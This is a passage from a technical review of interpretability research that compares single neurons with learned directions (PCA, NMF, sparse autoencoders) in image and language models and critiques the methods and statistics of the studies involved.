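and different values of z_A always give different values of z_B. They are strongly aligned if each neuron in A has its own counterpart in B whose value is a fixed multiple of it. Two rotated copies of a layer are weakly aligned but usually not strongly aligned.

By the theorem, if A and B are weakly aligned at two consecutive layers, every neuron of A that the task uses in the first of these layers must have a counterpart in B. The task uses a neuron if three conditions hold: its value crosses zero on the data, where ReLU switches it on or off; the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight; and its switching boundary is distinct from those of the other neurons.

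A small example shows why rotated axes fail. Suppose A has two neurons, and B's values before ReLU are A's values rotated by 45 degrees. The first neuron in A stays at 1 while the second rises from −0.1 to 0.1.

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before ReLU | (1, −0.1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) |
| A after ReLU | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) |
| B before ReLU | (0.78, 0.64) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.64, 0.78) |
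| B after ReLU | (0.78, 0.64) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.64, 0.78) |

After ReLU, A moves only during the second half, while B moves by the same amount in both halves. The weights into the next layer are linear, so they keep B's two steps equal. If A's next layer uses the second neuron, that layer also moves only in the second half. No linear map can then match A's next layer to B's without losing information, so the two networks can't be weakly aligned there.

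The general proof follows the same reasoning. Each neuron in A that the task uses creates a kink, a sudden change of slope, in the next layer's values where the neuron crosses zero. A linear map that loses no information can't remove a kink, so B must have a kink in the same place. B's kinks occur only where one of its own neurons crosses zero, so some neuron in B must be zero exactly where the neuron in A is. Two linear functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other.

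The multiple can be negative, in which case a neuron in B would be active where its counterpart in A is off, and their activation maps would highlight opposite parts of the picture. So even an exact match in this mathematical sense doesn't guarantee matching image regions.

The theorem also gives a minimum for the share of neurons that match:

share of A's neurons with a counterpart ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of neurons in A's layer, and m is the fewest neurons that any network of the same overall design could use in that layer and still solve the task. If a layer has 256 neurons and no such network could manage with fewer than 64, at least a quarter of A's neurons must have counterparts. A harder task raises m, and with it the minimum share of axes that must match. Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high in many real networks, but they haven't measured it. They suggest estimating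 it by pruning networks or retraining narrower ones.

The theorem's main assumption is weak alignment, which real networks satisfy only approximately. A second version allows for small errors, but its guarantee depends on constants that the researchers haven't calculated for any real architecture, so it is unclear how close two networks must be before the theorem implies anything useful about their neurons.

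Yamins and Nayebi also try to explain why networks would be weakly aligned. They prove that if two networks agree up to a linear map at a late layer, the agreement generally spreads back to earlier layers, along with the match between neurons. The proof assumes that the networks are minimal, which roughly means that their units compute functions distinct enough to separate, and that training avoids certain rare combinations of weights. There is some evidence for this pattern. AlexNet-like networks trained from different starting weights agree more closely just before each activation function than just after it, as though each linear step partly undoes the divergence caused by the previous activation function.

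The theorem covers ReLU and softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU. Yamins and Nayebi expect similar arguments to work for convolutional networks. If they do, the theorem would help explain why image networks share axes, without relying on Adam. But the theorem applies to both clean and mixed neurons. If one network uses a neuron that responds to poodles and cars to perform the task, and the other conditions hold, the second network must have the same neuron.

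### Weaker preferences where there is no activation function

For transformers, the theorem applies to the neurons in each layer's feedforward part (MLP), where there is an activation function. It doesn't single out any axes in the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi argue that two networks' residual streams can agree up to a linear map without sharing axes, and that this could explain why an earlier search for matching axes in image transformers found little.

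De Varda and colleagues nevertheless found a small preference for the original axes in the residual streams of 12 language models from six families. They ran the models on 627 sentences, averaged the activations over each sentence and compared one model, Pythia-160M, with the others. The average matching score was 0.27 in the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference, 0.021 before rounding, was positive in all 12 comparisons, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. One comparison was with a copy of Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. The two copies matched better, at 0.30, but their score dropped by about the same amount after rotation.

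Rotation removed less than a tenth of the score, so most of the match did not depend on the original axes. This may be because many coordinates vary together. If a few broad patterns account for much of the variation in both models, almost any direction will capture some of them.

Tests against other targets gave similar results:

| What the researchers matched to the model | Original axes | Random rotation |
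|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain responses to 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses to 243 other sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

De Varda and colleagues also matched single coordinates to linguistic features, such as whether a sentence was grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning was. Rotation lowered the average correlation by between 0.018 and 0.054, depending on the kind of feature. But for four of the five kinds, one to three of the 12 models did no better in their original axes than after rotation.

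They then used part of the data to search for the rotation that gave the best match, and tested it on the rest. This rotation scored much higher than the original axes for other models and for linguistic features, and somewhat higher for the brain. A single rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks did about as well as separate rotations fitted to each. The original axes of the residual stream are therefore better than random ones, but far from the best set.

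The preference also affected how widely the models spread information. The researchers fitted weights to predict a linguistic feature from all the coordinates at once. In every model, the largest weights fell on fewer coordinates with the original axes than with random ones.

Most of the preference came from training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, at five sizes and 29 stages of training. Before training, the difference between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003, which was not statistically significant. It rose to 0.014 by the end of training, with the largest increase after the first 30,000 of 143,000 steps.

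They suggest the stream might inherit its axes from the MLP neurons that write to it. If one coordinate receives most of its input from a few such neurons, it will respond much as they do, and if separately trained models have similar MLP neurons, their coordinates will match too. Adam could encourage this because it scales each connecting weight separately. They didn't test this explanation. One way to do so would be to compare models trained with Adam and OrthoAdam. The existing OrthoAdam results show that Adam produces large coordinates, but not that it produces shared ones.

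De Varda and colleagues also wonder whether axes are less special in language models than in image networks because one hidden state has to represent many kinds of information, from grammar to reasoning. But the weaker preference for axes could instead come from the choice of layer. The image networks were convolutional, and such networks usually apply an activation function after each layer, whereas the language models were measured in the residual stream, which has none.

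Image transformers can help separate the two. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, tested image networks of both kinds on brain scans of one person looking at photographs. They fitted weights to predict each voxel's response from all the units in a layer, then refitted using only the units with the largest weights. If a few original units predict the responses better than the same number of randomly rotated axes, the relevant information is concentrated on particular units.

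They found such units in several transformers, although the layer outputs they measured have no activation function. In some of these, small sets of units predicted brain activity as well as equally small sets of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. So the residual stream can have strongly preferred axes in image models, at least by this measure. But the measure shows how few units are enough to predict brain activity, not whether each one responds to one thing.

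The strength of the preference depended on the training method. Transformers with the same architecture had more specialised units when trained to match images with text, or trained on images without labels, than when trained to classify ImageNet images. Robinson and Bonner consider the optimiser a leading explanation for the special axes. But transformers usually learn with Adam or a similar optimiser whatever the task, so Adam alone probably doesn't explain the differences between tasks.

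## 2020 to 2026: neurons compared with learned directions in image models

Doumanoglou and colleagues learned a rotation that was a stronger alternative to the neurons than a random one, but they scored it against labels that people had already drawn. From 2020, several groups learned directions from a layer's activations and tested whether the pictures for these directions made more sense to people than those for neurons. The learned directions usually did better, but often by modest margins, and the design of some tests favoured them.

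### Principal components, NMF and sparse autoencoders

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Fur produces the activations (3, 1), a wheel produces (1, 3) and anything else produces (0, 0), with all three equally common. Both neurons respond to fur and to wheels, so each neuron's activation map mixes the two. A program given only these pairs of numbers has to find the fur direction and the wheel direction.

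Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Here the first component is (0.71, 0.71), on which fur and wheels both score 2.8. The second is (0.71, −0.71), on which fur scores 1.4 and wheels score −1.4. Neither component responds to fur alone. PCA can't give fur and wheels their own directions, because its components must be at right angles and (3, 1) and (1, 3) are not.

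Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) doesn't require right angles. It takes a table of activations A, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and approximates it as

A ≈ ZDᵀ

where Z and D contain no negative numbers. Each column of D is a direction, and each row of Z lists how much of each direction an input contains. In the example, NMF can use (3, 1) and (1, 3) and reproduce all the activations exactly. But the two neuron axes also reproduce them exactly, so the quality of the reconstruction can't decide between them. In practice, researchers usually ask for far fewer directions than there are neurons, so NMF can't simply return the neuron axes.

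A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks the tie with a penalty. Its encoder turns a list of activations h into a list of feature values f, and its decoder turns these back into activations:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

h′ = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts the weights W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d to minimise

loss = ‖h − h′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total feature activity, weighted by λ. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Its length is usually fixed at 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W_d. The feature activity for fur is 3 + 1 = 4 if the directions are the neuron axes, but only √10, or about 3.2, if one direction lies along (3, 1). The penalty therefore favours one feature for fur and another for wheels. Some SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest feature values instead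 of using a penalty.

An SAE can have many more features than the layer has neurons, so in principle it can separate features in superposition, which PCA can't do because it never gives more directions than there are neurons. In a convolutional layer, one can run the SAE's encoder at every position and draw each feature's activation map over the image, as one would for a neuron.

### Principal components in AlexNet

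Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compared principal components with neurons in AlexNet. To show what changes along each direction, they took points between its lowest and highest values and made a row of image patches with activations close to each point. They showed 22 participants each row in order and shuffled, and asked which version had a coherent transition. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer. The largest differences were in conv2 and the first two fully connected layers.

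These rows cover a direction's whole range, which top images don't. But a direction can pass this test even if it responds to more than one thing. For example, a component that runs from wheels at one end to fur at the other would produce a row that is easy to put in order. The leading components also vary more than neurons do, so the images at the two ends may differ more, which could make the order easier to see. Two of the three layers with the largest differences have no activation maps.

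Dey and colleagues also measured how completely each set of directions describes a layer. In the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components accounted for 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 2,782 of the 4,096 neurons. PCA was bound to need fewer directions, because it finds the ones that capture the most variance. Measuring how much accuracy falls when directions are removed is a fairer comparison. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. This shows that AlexNet relies on patterns spread over many neurons, but it doesn't show that each pattern has one meaning.

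### An automatic judge

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used a program instead of human participants to score how interpretable a direction is. The score is the average similarity among the five images that activate the direction most. They mostly measured similarity with LPIPS, which uses a trained network to estimate how alike two pictures look to people.

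To check this measure, they used an earlier study in which people saw pictures that activated a neuron strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would also activate it strongly. They gave the program the same task, and it picked the new picture most similar to the strong examples. Its choices agreed moderately well with people's in the early layers of a 50-layer ResNet, with a score (AUC) of up to 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1. Agreement was worse in later layers, so they limited their comparison of directions to an early, 256-neuron layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

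The best directions came from K-means, which groups images with similar activations and uses the centre of each group as a direction. These directions scored higher than the neurons and than directions from PCA, NMF and an SAE. Klindt and colleagues then split the neurons into a more and a less interpretable half and ran K-means on each. The new directions scored higher than the neurons in both cases, even in the more interpretable half.

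K-means had an advantage, though, because it groups images with similar activations, and the index gives higher scores to directions whose top images look similar. The method therefore comes close to optimising the score directly. The people in the earlier study had judged only neurons, so it is unclear whether they would agree with the index about K-means directions. The result also provides little evidence about image regions, because Klindt and colleagues averaged each channel over all positions before they looked for directions.

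### A larger test with people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran the largest of these comparisons with human participants. The right of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a learned direction, the left showed nine contrasting images, and the middle showed two new ones. Participants had to choose the new image that shared a pattern with those on the right, so guessing would be correct half the time.

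The researchers tested 80 neurons in a 50-layer ResNet and 80 in VGG-16, and paired each neuron with a learned direction. To get this direction, they took the 300 images that activated the neuron most, used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to find ten directions in the whole layer's activations for those images, and kept the one that was most often the strongest.

In the first experiment, participants could sometimes choose correctly without seeing any pattern. For example, if the images on the right all show fish and those on the left all show dogs, a new image of a fish is the obvious choice. For the second and third experiments, the researchers therefore picked contrasting images from the same or related categories. They recruited 481 people in total and analysed the answers of the 392 who completed the experiments successfully.

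| Experiment | Participants analysed | Correct with neurons | Correct with NMF directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet, matched categories | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, matched categories | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise a pattern, the second row means they recognised one in about 52% of trials with neurons and 70% of those with NMF directions. So the learned directions were clearer, but many neurons were clear too. Scores for NMF directions rose with depth in both networks, while scores for neurons showed no significant trend.

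Colin and colleagues also checked whether the network uses the NMF directions that gave the clearer pictures. They estimated that its output was at least as sensitive to these directions as to the matching neurons.

Colin and colleagues searched for each direction's top images among only 2,900 of the 50,000 available, taking the 2,500 that activated the matching neuron most and the 400 that activated it least. The neurons' top images were chosen from all 50,000. This weakens the comparison, because a direction could respond strongly to something unrelated in the other 47,100 images without this showing up in the test. The comparison shows that NMF can pick a clearer pattern out of the images that activate a neuron, but not that the resulting direction responds only to that pattern. Colin and colleagues leave directions learned from a full layer's activations to future work.

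They also measured how close the NMF directions were to single neurons. For a direction d in a layer with p neurons, the score is

(√p − Σ|dᵢ| / ‖d‖) / (√p − 1)

The score is 1 for a single neuron and 0 for a direction spread evenly over the whole layer. It averaged 0.40 in the ResNet and 0.45 in VGG-16. In a layer with 256 neurons, a direction spread evenly over 100 of them would score (16 − 10) / 15 = 0.40. That is many more neurons than the eight to 16 that Fong and Vedaldi found best for highlighting objects and parts in AlexNet's conv5. One likely reason is that NMF had only ten directions to account for everything in 300 images, so each may blend several features.

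Colin and colleagues interpret the lower score in the ResNet as a sign of more superposition. But features that are rotated away from the neuron axes without being in superposition would also lower the score.

### A pilot with generated images

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 random neurons with 100 random SAE features in a convolutional version of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. The layer studied has 768 channels. The SAE was a variant with thousands of features, at most 64 of which could be active at once.

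For each neuron or feature, they used an image generator to make four realistic pictures that activated it strongly. The language model GPT-5.4 then rated how clearly the four pictures shared a concept, from 1 (no visible concept) to 4 (a very clear one). A neuron or feature counted as a success if its rating passed 2.5.

| | Average rating (1 to 4) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
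| SAE features | 2.90 | 74% |

The difference in success rate looks large partly because of the threshold. The model gave whole-number ratings, so a one-point change from 2 to 3 turns a failure into a success. The average ratings differ by only 0.66.

This was a small pilot with a single AI judge. In another part of the paper, four people rated pictures of SAE features made by the same method. Their overall average was close to GPT-5.4's, but their individual averages ranged from 2.31 to 3.57, and they didn't rate neurons. The generator could also have affected the result. The researchers developed their method for SAE features, so it might work less well on neurons for reasons unrelated to what the neurons mean.

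### What weaker activations add

Most of these comparisons are based on images that strongly activate a direction. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) asked how much of a neuron's effect on the network comes from such images. They set each channel of a 50-layer ResNet to zero, one at a time, and measured the changes in accuracy and loss on every image in ImageNet's validation set. They then ranked the images by the channel's average activation and added up the changes, starting with the highest-ranked image.

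| Images with the highest activation | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last block of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Each image in the top 0.2% matters nearly eight times as much as an average image, but there are so few such images that almost all of the effect comes from the others. The measure may somewhat exaggerate the others' share because it counts every change as positive, whether removing the neuron helped or hurt, so small, meaningless changes on thousands of images add up.

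A neuron's weaker activations can also come from different kinds of images than its strongest ones. Neuron 136 in the last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but its weaker activations come mainly from dogs and similar animals. Other neurons are more consistent. Neuron 140's activations come from birds at every level, although the kinds of bird change.

Suppose, for example, that a channel has an activation of 10 on snow, which appears in one picture in 200, and 2 on dogs, which appear in one picture in ten. Suppose also that both cover the same area when they appear. In 1,000 pictures, snow contributes 5 × 10 = 50 to the channel's total activation and dogs contribute 100 × 2 = 200. A map that keeps only the strongest activations would highlight snow and no dogs. The label "snow" would then be correct for every highlighted region but leave out dogs, which account for 80% of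 the total activation.

Network Dissection thresholds activations at individual positions, whereas Oikarinen and Weng ranked whole images by average activation, so their percentages don't apply directly to Network Dissection. A small region of high activation might pass Network Dissection's threshold even if the image's average activation is low. But both methods leave out the neuron's lower activations.

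Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × snow + 1 × dog, and testing how well this predicts its activation on new images. In the ResNet's last block, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.12 for Network Dissection's labels. They also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's behaviour. The average score was 0.07, where 1 is a perfect replacement and 0 is no better than using the neuron's average activation. They think much of the problem is that many neurons have no simple description, though better descriptions or a better way to predict activations from them might also help.

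People can judge labels over the full range too, but it is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that having three people check one label against every image in a dataset would cost about $600. Paid workers also made mistakes on about 13% of images, so for a rare concept that appears in 1% of images, wrong "yes" answers would outnumber right ones by about 15 to one. By choosing the most informative images and combining workers' answers statistically, the researchers cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. Descriptions based on weighted sums did best overall here too.

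Learned directions can have the same problem as neurons. Zhou, Luo and colleagues generated pictures for one SAE feature at increasing levels of activation. The pictures showed green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court, at low levels and a tennis ball at high levels. A court and a ball are related, unlike snow and dogs, but a label based on the top images would still leave out the court.

### Vision transformers can store information in the wrong place

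In a convolutional network, the receptive field limits which part of the image can affect an activation. Vision transformers usually have no such limit. They cut the picture into square patches and represent each patch as a vector, called a token. In each attention layer, every patch receives a weighted sum of information from all the patches:

information added at patch i = Σ aᵢⱼVxⱼ

Here xⱼ is the vector at patch j, V is a learned matrix, and the weights aᵢⱼ sum to 1 over all j. The model computes new weights for each image, so even in the first layer, a patch can receive information from anywhere in the image.

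Suppose a picture shows a dog against the sky, and a patch of sky gives a weight of 0.9 to a patch on the dog and 0.1 to itself. If fur contributes 1 at the dog and 0 in the sky, the sky patch receives 0.9. A later neuron that responds only to fur would then activate at the sky patch, so its activation map would show the wrong location even though the neuron is monosemantic.

Information about the patch itself can survive in the residual stream, so displacement isn't inevitable, but there is evidence that it is common. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) compares each patch's vector with that of the CLS token, an extra token that summarises the whole image. In models trained on ImageNet, the patches most similar to the CLS token tended to lie in the background, from the start of training.

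The paper attributes this to training with a single label for the whole image, combined with long-range attention, which lets the model spread information about the object into the background. Using larger patches, which leaves fewer background patches, moved the best matches towards the object, as did restricting attention to small windows. Both changes slightly lowered accuracy. The shift in matches supports the explanation, although the comparison used whole vectors rather than single neurons.

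Some background patches also have vectors much longer than the rest. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a version of DINOv2, an earlier DINO model, with four extra tokens called registers, which don't correspond to any part of the picture. The unusually long vectors then appeared only in the registers. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, adds that the long background vectors attract a large share of attention across many images, and that registers move this effect without removing it.

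Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the long vectors to a small set of "register neurons". When they activated these neurons at other positions, the long vectors appeared there instead. They could also add an empty token to a trained model and move the long vectors into it without retraining. This made the attention maps cleaner, and the model performed about as well on other tasks as models retrained with registers.

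A register neuron's activation map highlights a few patches of sky or wall, but the model seems to use these patches mainly for storage, since it works well when the same activity is moved to an added token outside the image. Judged by its map alone, the neuron could easily be mistaken for a detector of plain backgrounds. The stored information seems to describe the image as a whole. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) reports that Jiang and colleagues found a simple classifier could recognise ImageNet classes from the added token with accuracy competitive with the CLS token's.

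Replacing neurons with SAE features doesn't solve this problem. If the activations at a sky patch contain information about fur, an SAE may learn a separate feature for fur, but the feature's map will still highlight the sky. Covering parts of the image, as Zeiler and Fergus did, would be a better test. If the activation at the sky patch drops when a square covers the dog but not when it covers the sky, the activation depends on the dog.

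### How much depends on the method

A trained network has a fixed set of neurons, but learned directions depend on the method used to find them, its settings and the number of directions the researcher requests. Colin and colleagues chose NMF partly because SAE results are sensitive to training settings. They also note that SAEs can learn directions with negative entries, which activations can never match after ReLU.

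*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by the group behind the AlexNet study, compared methods for finding directions on an artificial layer where the right answer was known. The layer had 28 edge filters that differed only in the angle of the edges, their spacing, and which side was dark. PCA found the spacing and the dark side but missed the angle, and NMF found none of the three. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions, found them all. In the first layer of GoogLeNet, ICA found all seven kinds of variation that the researchers expected, while PCA found five. The researchers judged the results by eye and knew what they were looking for, so this is better evidence that the methods differ than that one of them is right.

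Two SAEs trained on the same layer can therefore divide up the same picture differently. One might have a single feature for dogs, and the other separate features for snouts and fur. Both sets of maps could be easy to understand, but it would be hard to argue that either shows the layer's true features. SAEs also leave out some of the layer's activity. Zhou, Luo and colleagues trained theirs until it explained 85% of the layer's variance, so the other 15% doesn't appear in any feature's map.

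A more serious objection is that SAEs can also score well on untrained networks with random weights. Because the data already have structure, even a random network tends to give similar activations to similar pictures, so an SAE can find directions whose top images look alike. Klindt and colleagues mention an earlier study of language models that asked whether interpretable directions come from the model or from the data. For image models, researchers could test this by comparing neurons and SAE features in both a trained network and an untrained copy. If the SAE features had a similar advantage in both, that advantage would be little evidence of what the network had learned. Colin and colleagues tested only trained networks, as did Zhou, Luo and colleagues in their pilot, so neither study can rule out that the advantage comes from the data.

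## 2026: the renewed case for neurons, from language models

By 2023, language models seemed to give the clearest evidence against interpreting single neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata recalls a study of a small one-layer model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An automated study that he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many researchers turned to SAEs instead. In 2026, several groups went back to neurons and found them more useful than expected. If neurons in language models are interpretable after all, the case against neurons in image networks is weaker too, although experiments on text can't test whether neurons can be attributed to image regions.

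The neurons in question are those in a transformer's MLPs. Each one reads from the residual stream, computes an activation hᵢ and adds that multiple of a fixed vector wᵢ back to the stream:

MLP output = Σ hᵢwᵢ

### How few neurons a task needs

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of neurons that could carry out a task. They call such a set, with the connections between its members, a circuit. It is sparse if it contains only a small part of the model. To test a circuit, they measured performance, m, after setting some neurons to their averages:

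faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means with every neuron set to its average value. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0 with nothing. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 0.4, the circuit's completeness is 0.1. Despite the name, a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't do the task without it.

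The main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher score than "is", and m is the difference between the two scores. Some sentences have another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence templates, the researchers chose neurons using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs.

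Earlier studies had found that circuits made of SAE features were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. Arora and colleagues closed this gap in Llama 3.1 8B with two changes. One was to treat the activations hᵢ as the neurons, where earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP output. A single active neuron changes nearly all 4,096 output coordinates, so keeping its effect can require keeping thousands of them. Using the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because an element-wise operation gives the activations a privileged basis, which the output lacks.

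The other change was to the method for ranking neurons. Ablating every neuron separately would be slow, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect as

Δh × ∂m/∂h

where Δh is the difference in its activation between the two sentences of a pair, and ∂m/∂h is how fast m changes with the activation. This slope varies along the way from one activation to the other. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points, which is slow and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their current values. The activation function in Llama multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x, for instance, and RelP treats that number as a constant. The model then behaves linearly around the given sentence, and one calculation is enough. The final tests still used the original model.

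With both changes, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller for the same performance, and tests on two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion.

The circuit is small partly because the task is narrow. The two sentences in a pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The neurons held at their averages can still carry what the sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next. So the 200 neurons carry the information about grammatical number but couldn't produce the sentence by themselves.

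### Steering cities, states and capitals

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" An earlier study had used learned features to find intermediate steps for Dallas, Texas and Austin in a different model. In Llama, 257 neurons contributed substantially to the answer. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

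They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, as one would expect if these neurons identify the state. In most of a larger set of 50 questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

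This is good evidence that neurons can carry identifiable steps of a computation. But the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. Even so, some neurons don't clearly fit their groups. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons has a description about words ending in "un". Steering shows what these neurons do for these questions, but they may do other things on other inputs.

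### Small circuits from neurons with several uses

A circuit can contain few neurons even if each of them has many uses. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and the model performs 500 tasks, each using 20 neurons. Each circuit contains only 2% of the layer's neurons, but the average neuron belongs to ten circuits. Sentences chosen for one task mostly lack the inputs that trigger the neuron's other nine uses, so it seems to have only one. Similarly, the neuron in the earlier example that responds to both poodles and cars would look like a pure car detector in a test without poodles.

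Sparse circuits are evidence against very widely distributed features, but not against features shared among small groups of neurons. If the model spread the subject's grammatical number evenly over 10,000 neurons, no set of 200 could control the verb.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, addressed how concepts share a neuron more directly by looking at what the neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it is about the Gospel writer, though these inputs have little in common. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

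That is hard to reconcile with the kind of sharing in the poodle example, where the shared neuron adds to both the poodle output and the car output whenever it is active, and the rest of the network cancels the unwanted part. If Llama relied heavily on this arrangement, double contributions should be common. The 1% figure depends on the tool that translates each neuron's output into concepts, because concepts the tool misses are not counted.

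Linsefors (2026) gives theoretical reasons for a similar view in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This would fit the weak preference for single coordinates that de Varda and colleagues found in the residual stream.

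A neuron like the one for "John" would still be a problem for attributing neurons to image regions, because an activation map shows where a neuron responds, not what it contributes to the output. For example, if a neuron in a scene classifier added evidence for "harbour" whenever it detected a mast or a crane, its map would highlight two different objects, even though its effect had one clear meaning.

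### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata offers another explanation for neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things. He helped find the dog and car circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, but now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. He attributes most apparent mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one response and gains others during training, each related to something it already responds to.

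His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might find no connection between "iy" and "do it yourself", because they are connected only through "diy".

Superposition and recursive generalization predict different changes in a neuron's responses during training. Under superposition, two features can share a neuron simply because they rarely occur together, so a new response need not resemble the old ones. Recursive generalization predicts that each new response will have a recognisable link to an earlier one. Researchers can test these predictions by saving copies of a network during training and following individual neurons across them, as Cammarata has done informally.

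People can find links between almost any two things in a few steps. In a convincing test, judges would rate the links between pairs of responses, some of them successive responses from one neuron and others taken from different neurons, without knowing which were which. If the same-neuron pairs scored no higher, that would suggest the apparent branches were imagined.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Neurons in this kind of model can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and a pole is one of those two signs. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two poles with one main job each. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main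 job on each side, and for some of those the two jobs would be different.

Cammarata says that the numbers depend on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, but Chris Potts of Stanford University said it amounts to little more than a hunch (newsroomamerica.com, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that it stretches the word "readable" too far (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, 2026).

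### Predicting when a neuron fires

Cammarata and four colleagues at the AI company Goodfire followed the essay with a more formal study of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They grouped the occasions on which a neuron fires into "modes", according to which earlier neurons activate it and how later neurons use its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

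AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy "vs random text". That wording suggests that the test mixed passages in which the neuron fires with random ones, so the accuracy would depend on the proportions the researchers chose. In a comparable test for SAE features, EleutherAI combined passages that activated a feature to various degrees with 20 random passages that did not activate it.

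The table shows how much this matters, assuming the predictions are right for 95% of passages in which the neuron fires and 95% of those in which it is silent.

| Passages in which the neuron fires | Accuracy of always predicting silence | Predicted firings that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 68% |
| 1% | 99% | 16% |

A score of 95% is far better than guessing in a balanced test, but the same ability would produce mostly false alarms in ordinary text, where a selective neuron is inactive almost everywhere. Random passages are also easy to rule out. The description "Colorado" would separate passages about Colorado from random text even if the neuron responded only to the state's ski resorts. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem in their image experiments by choosing contrasting pictures from related categories.

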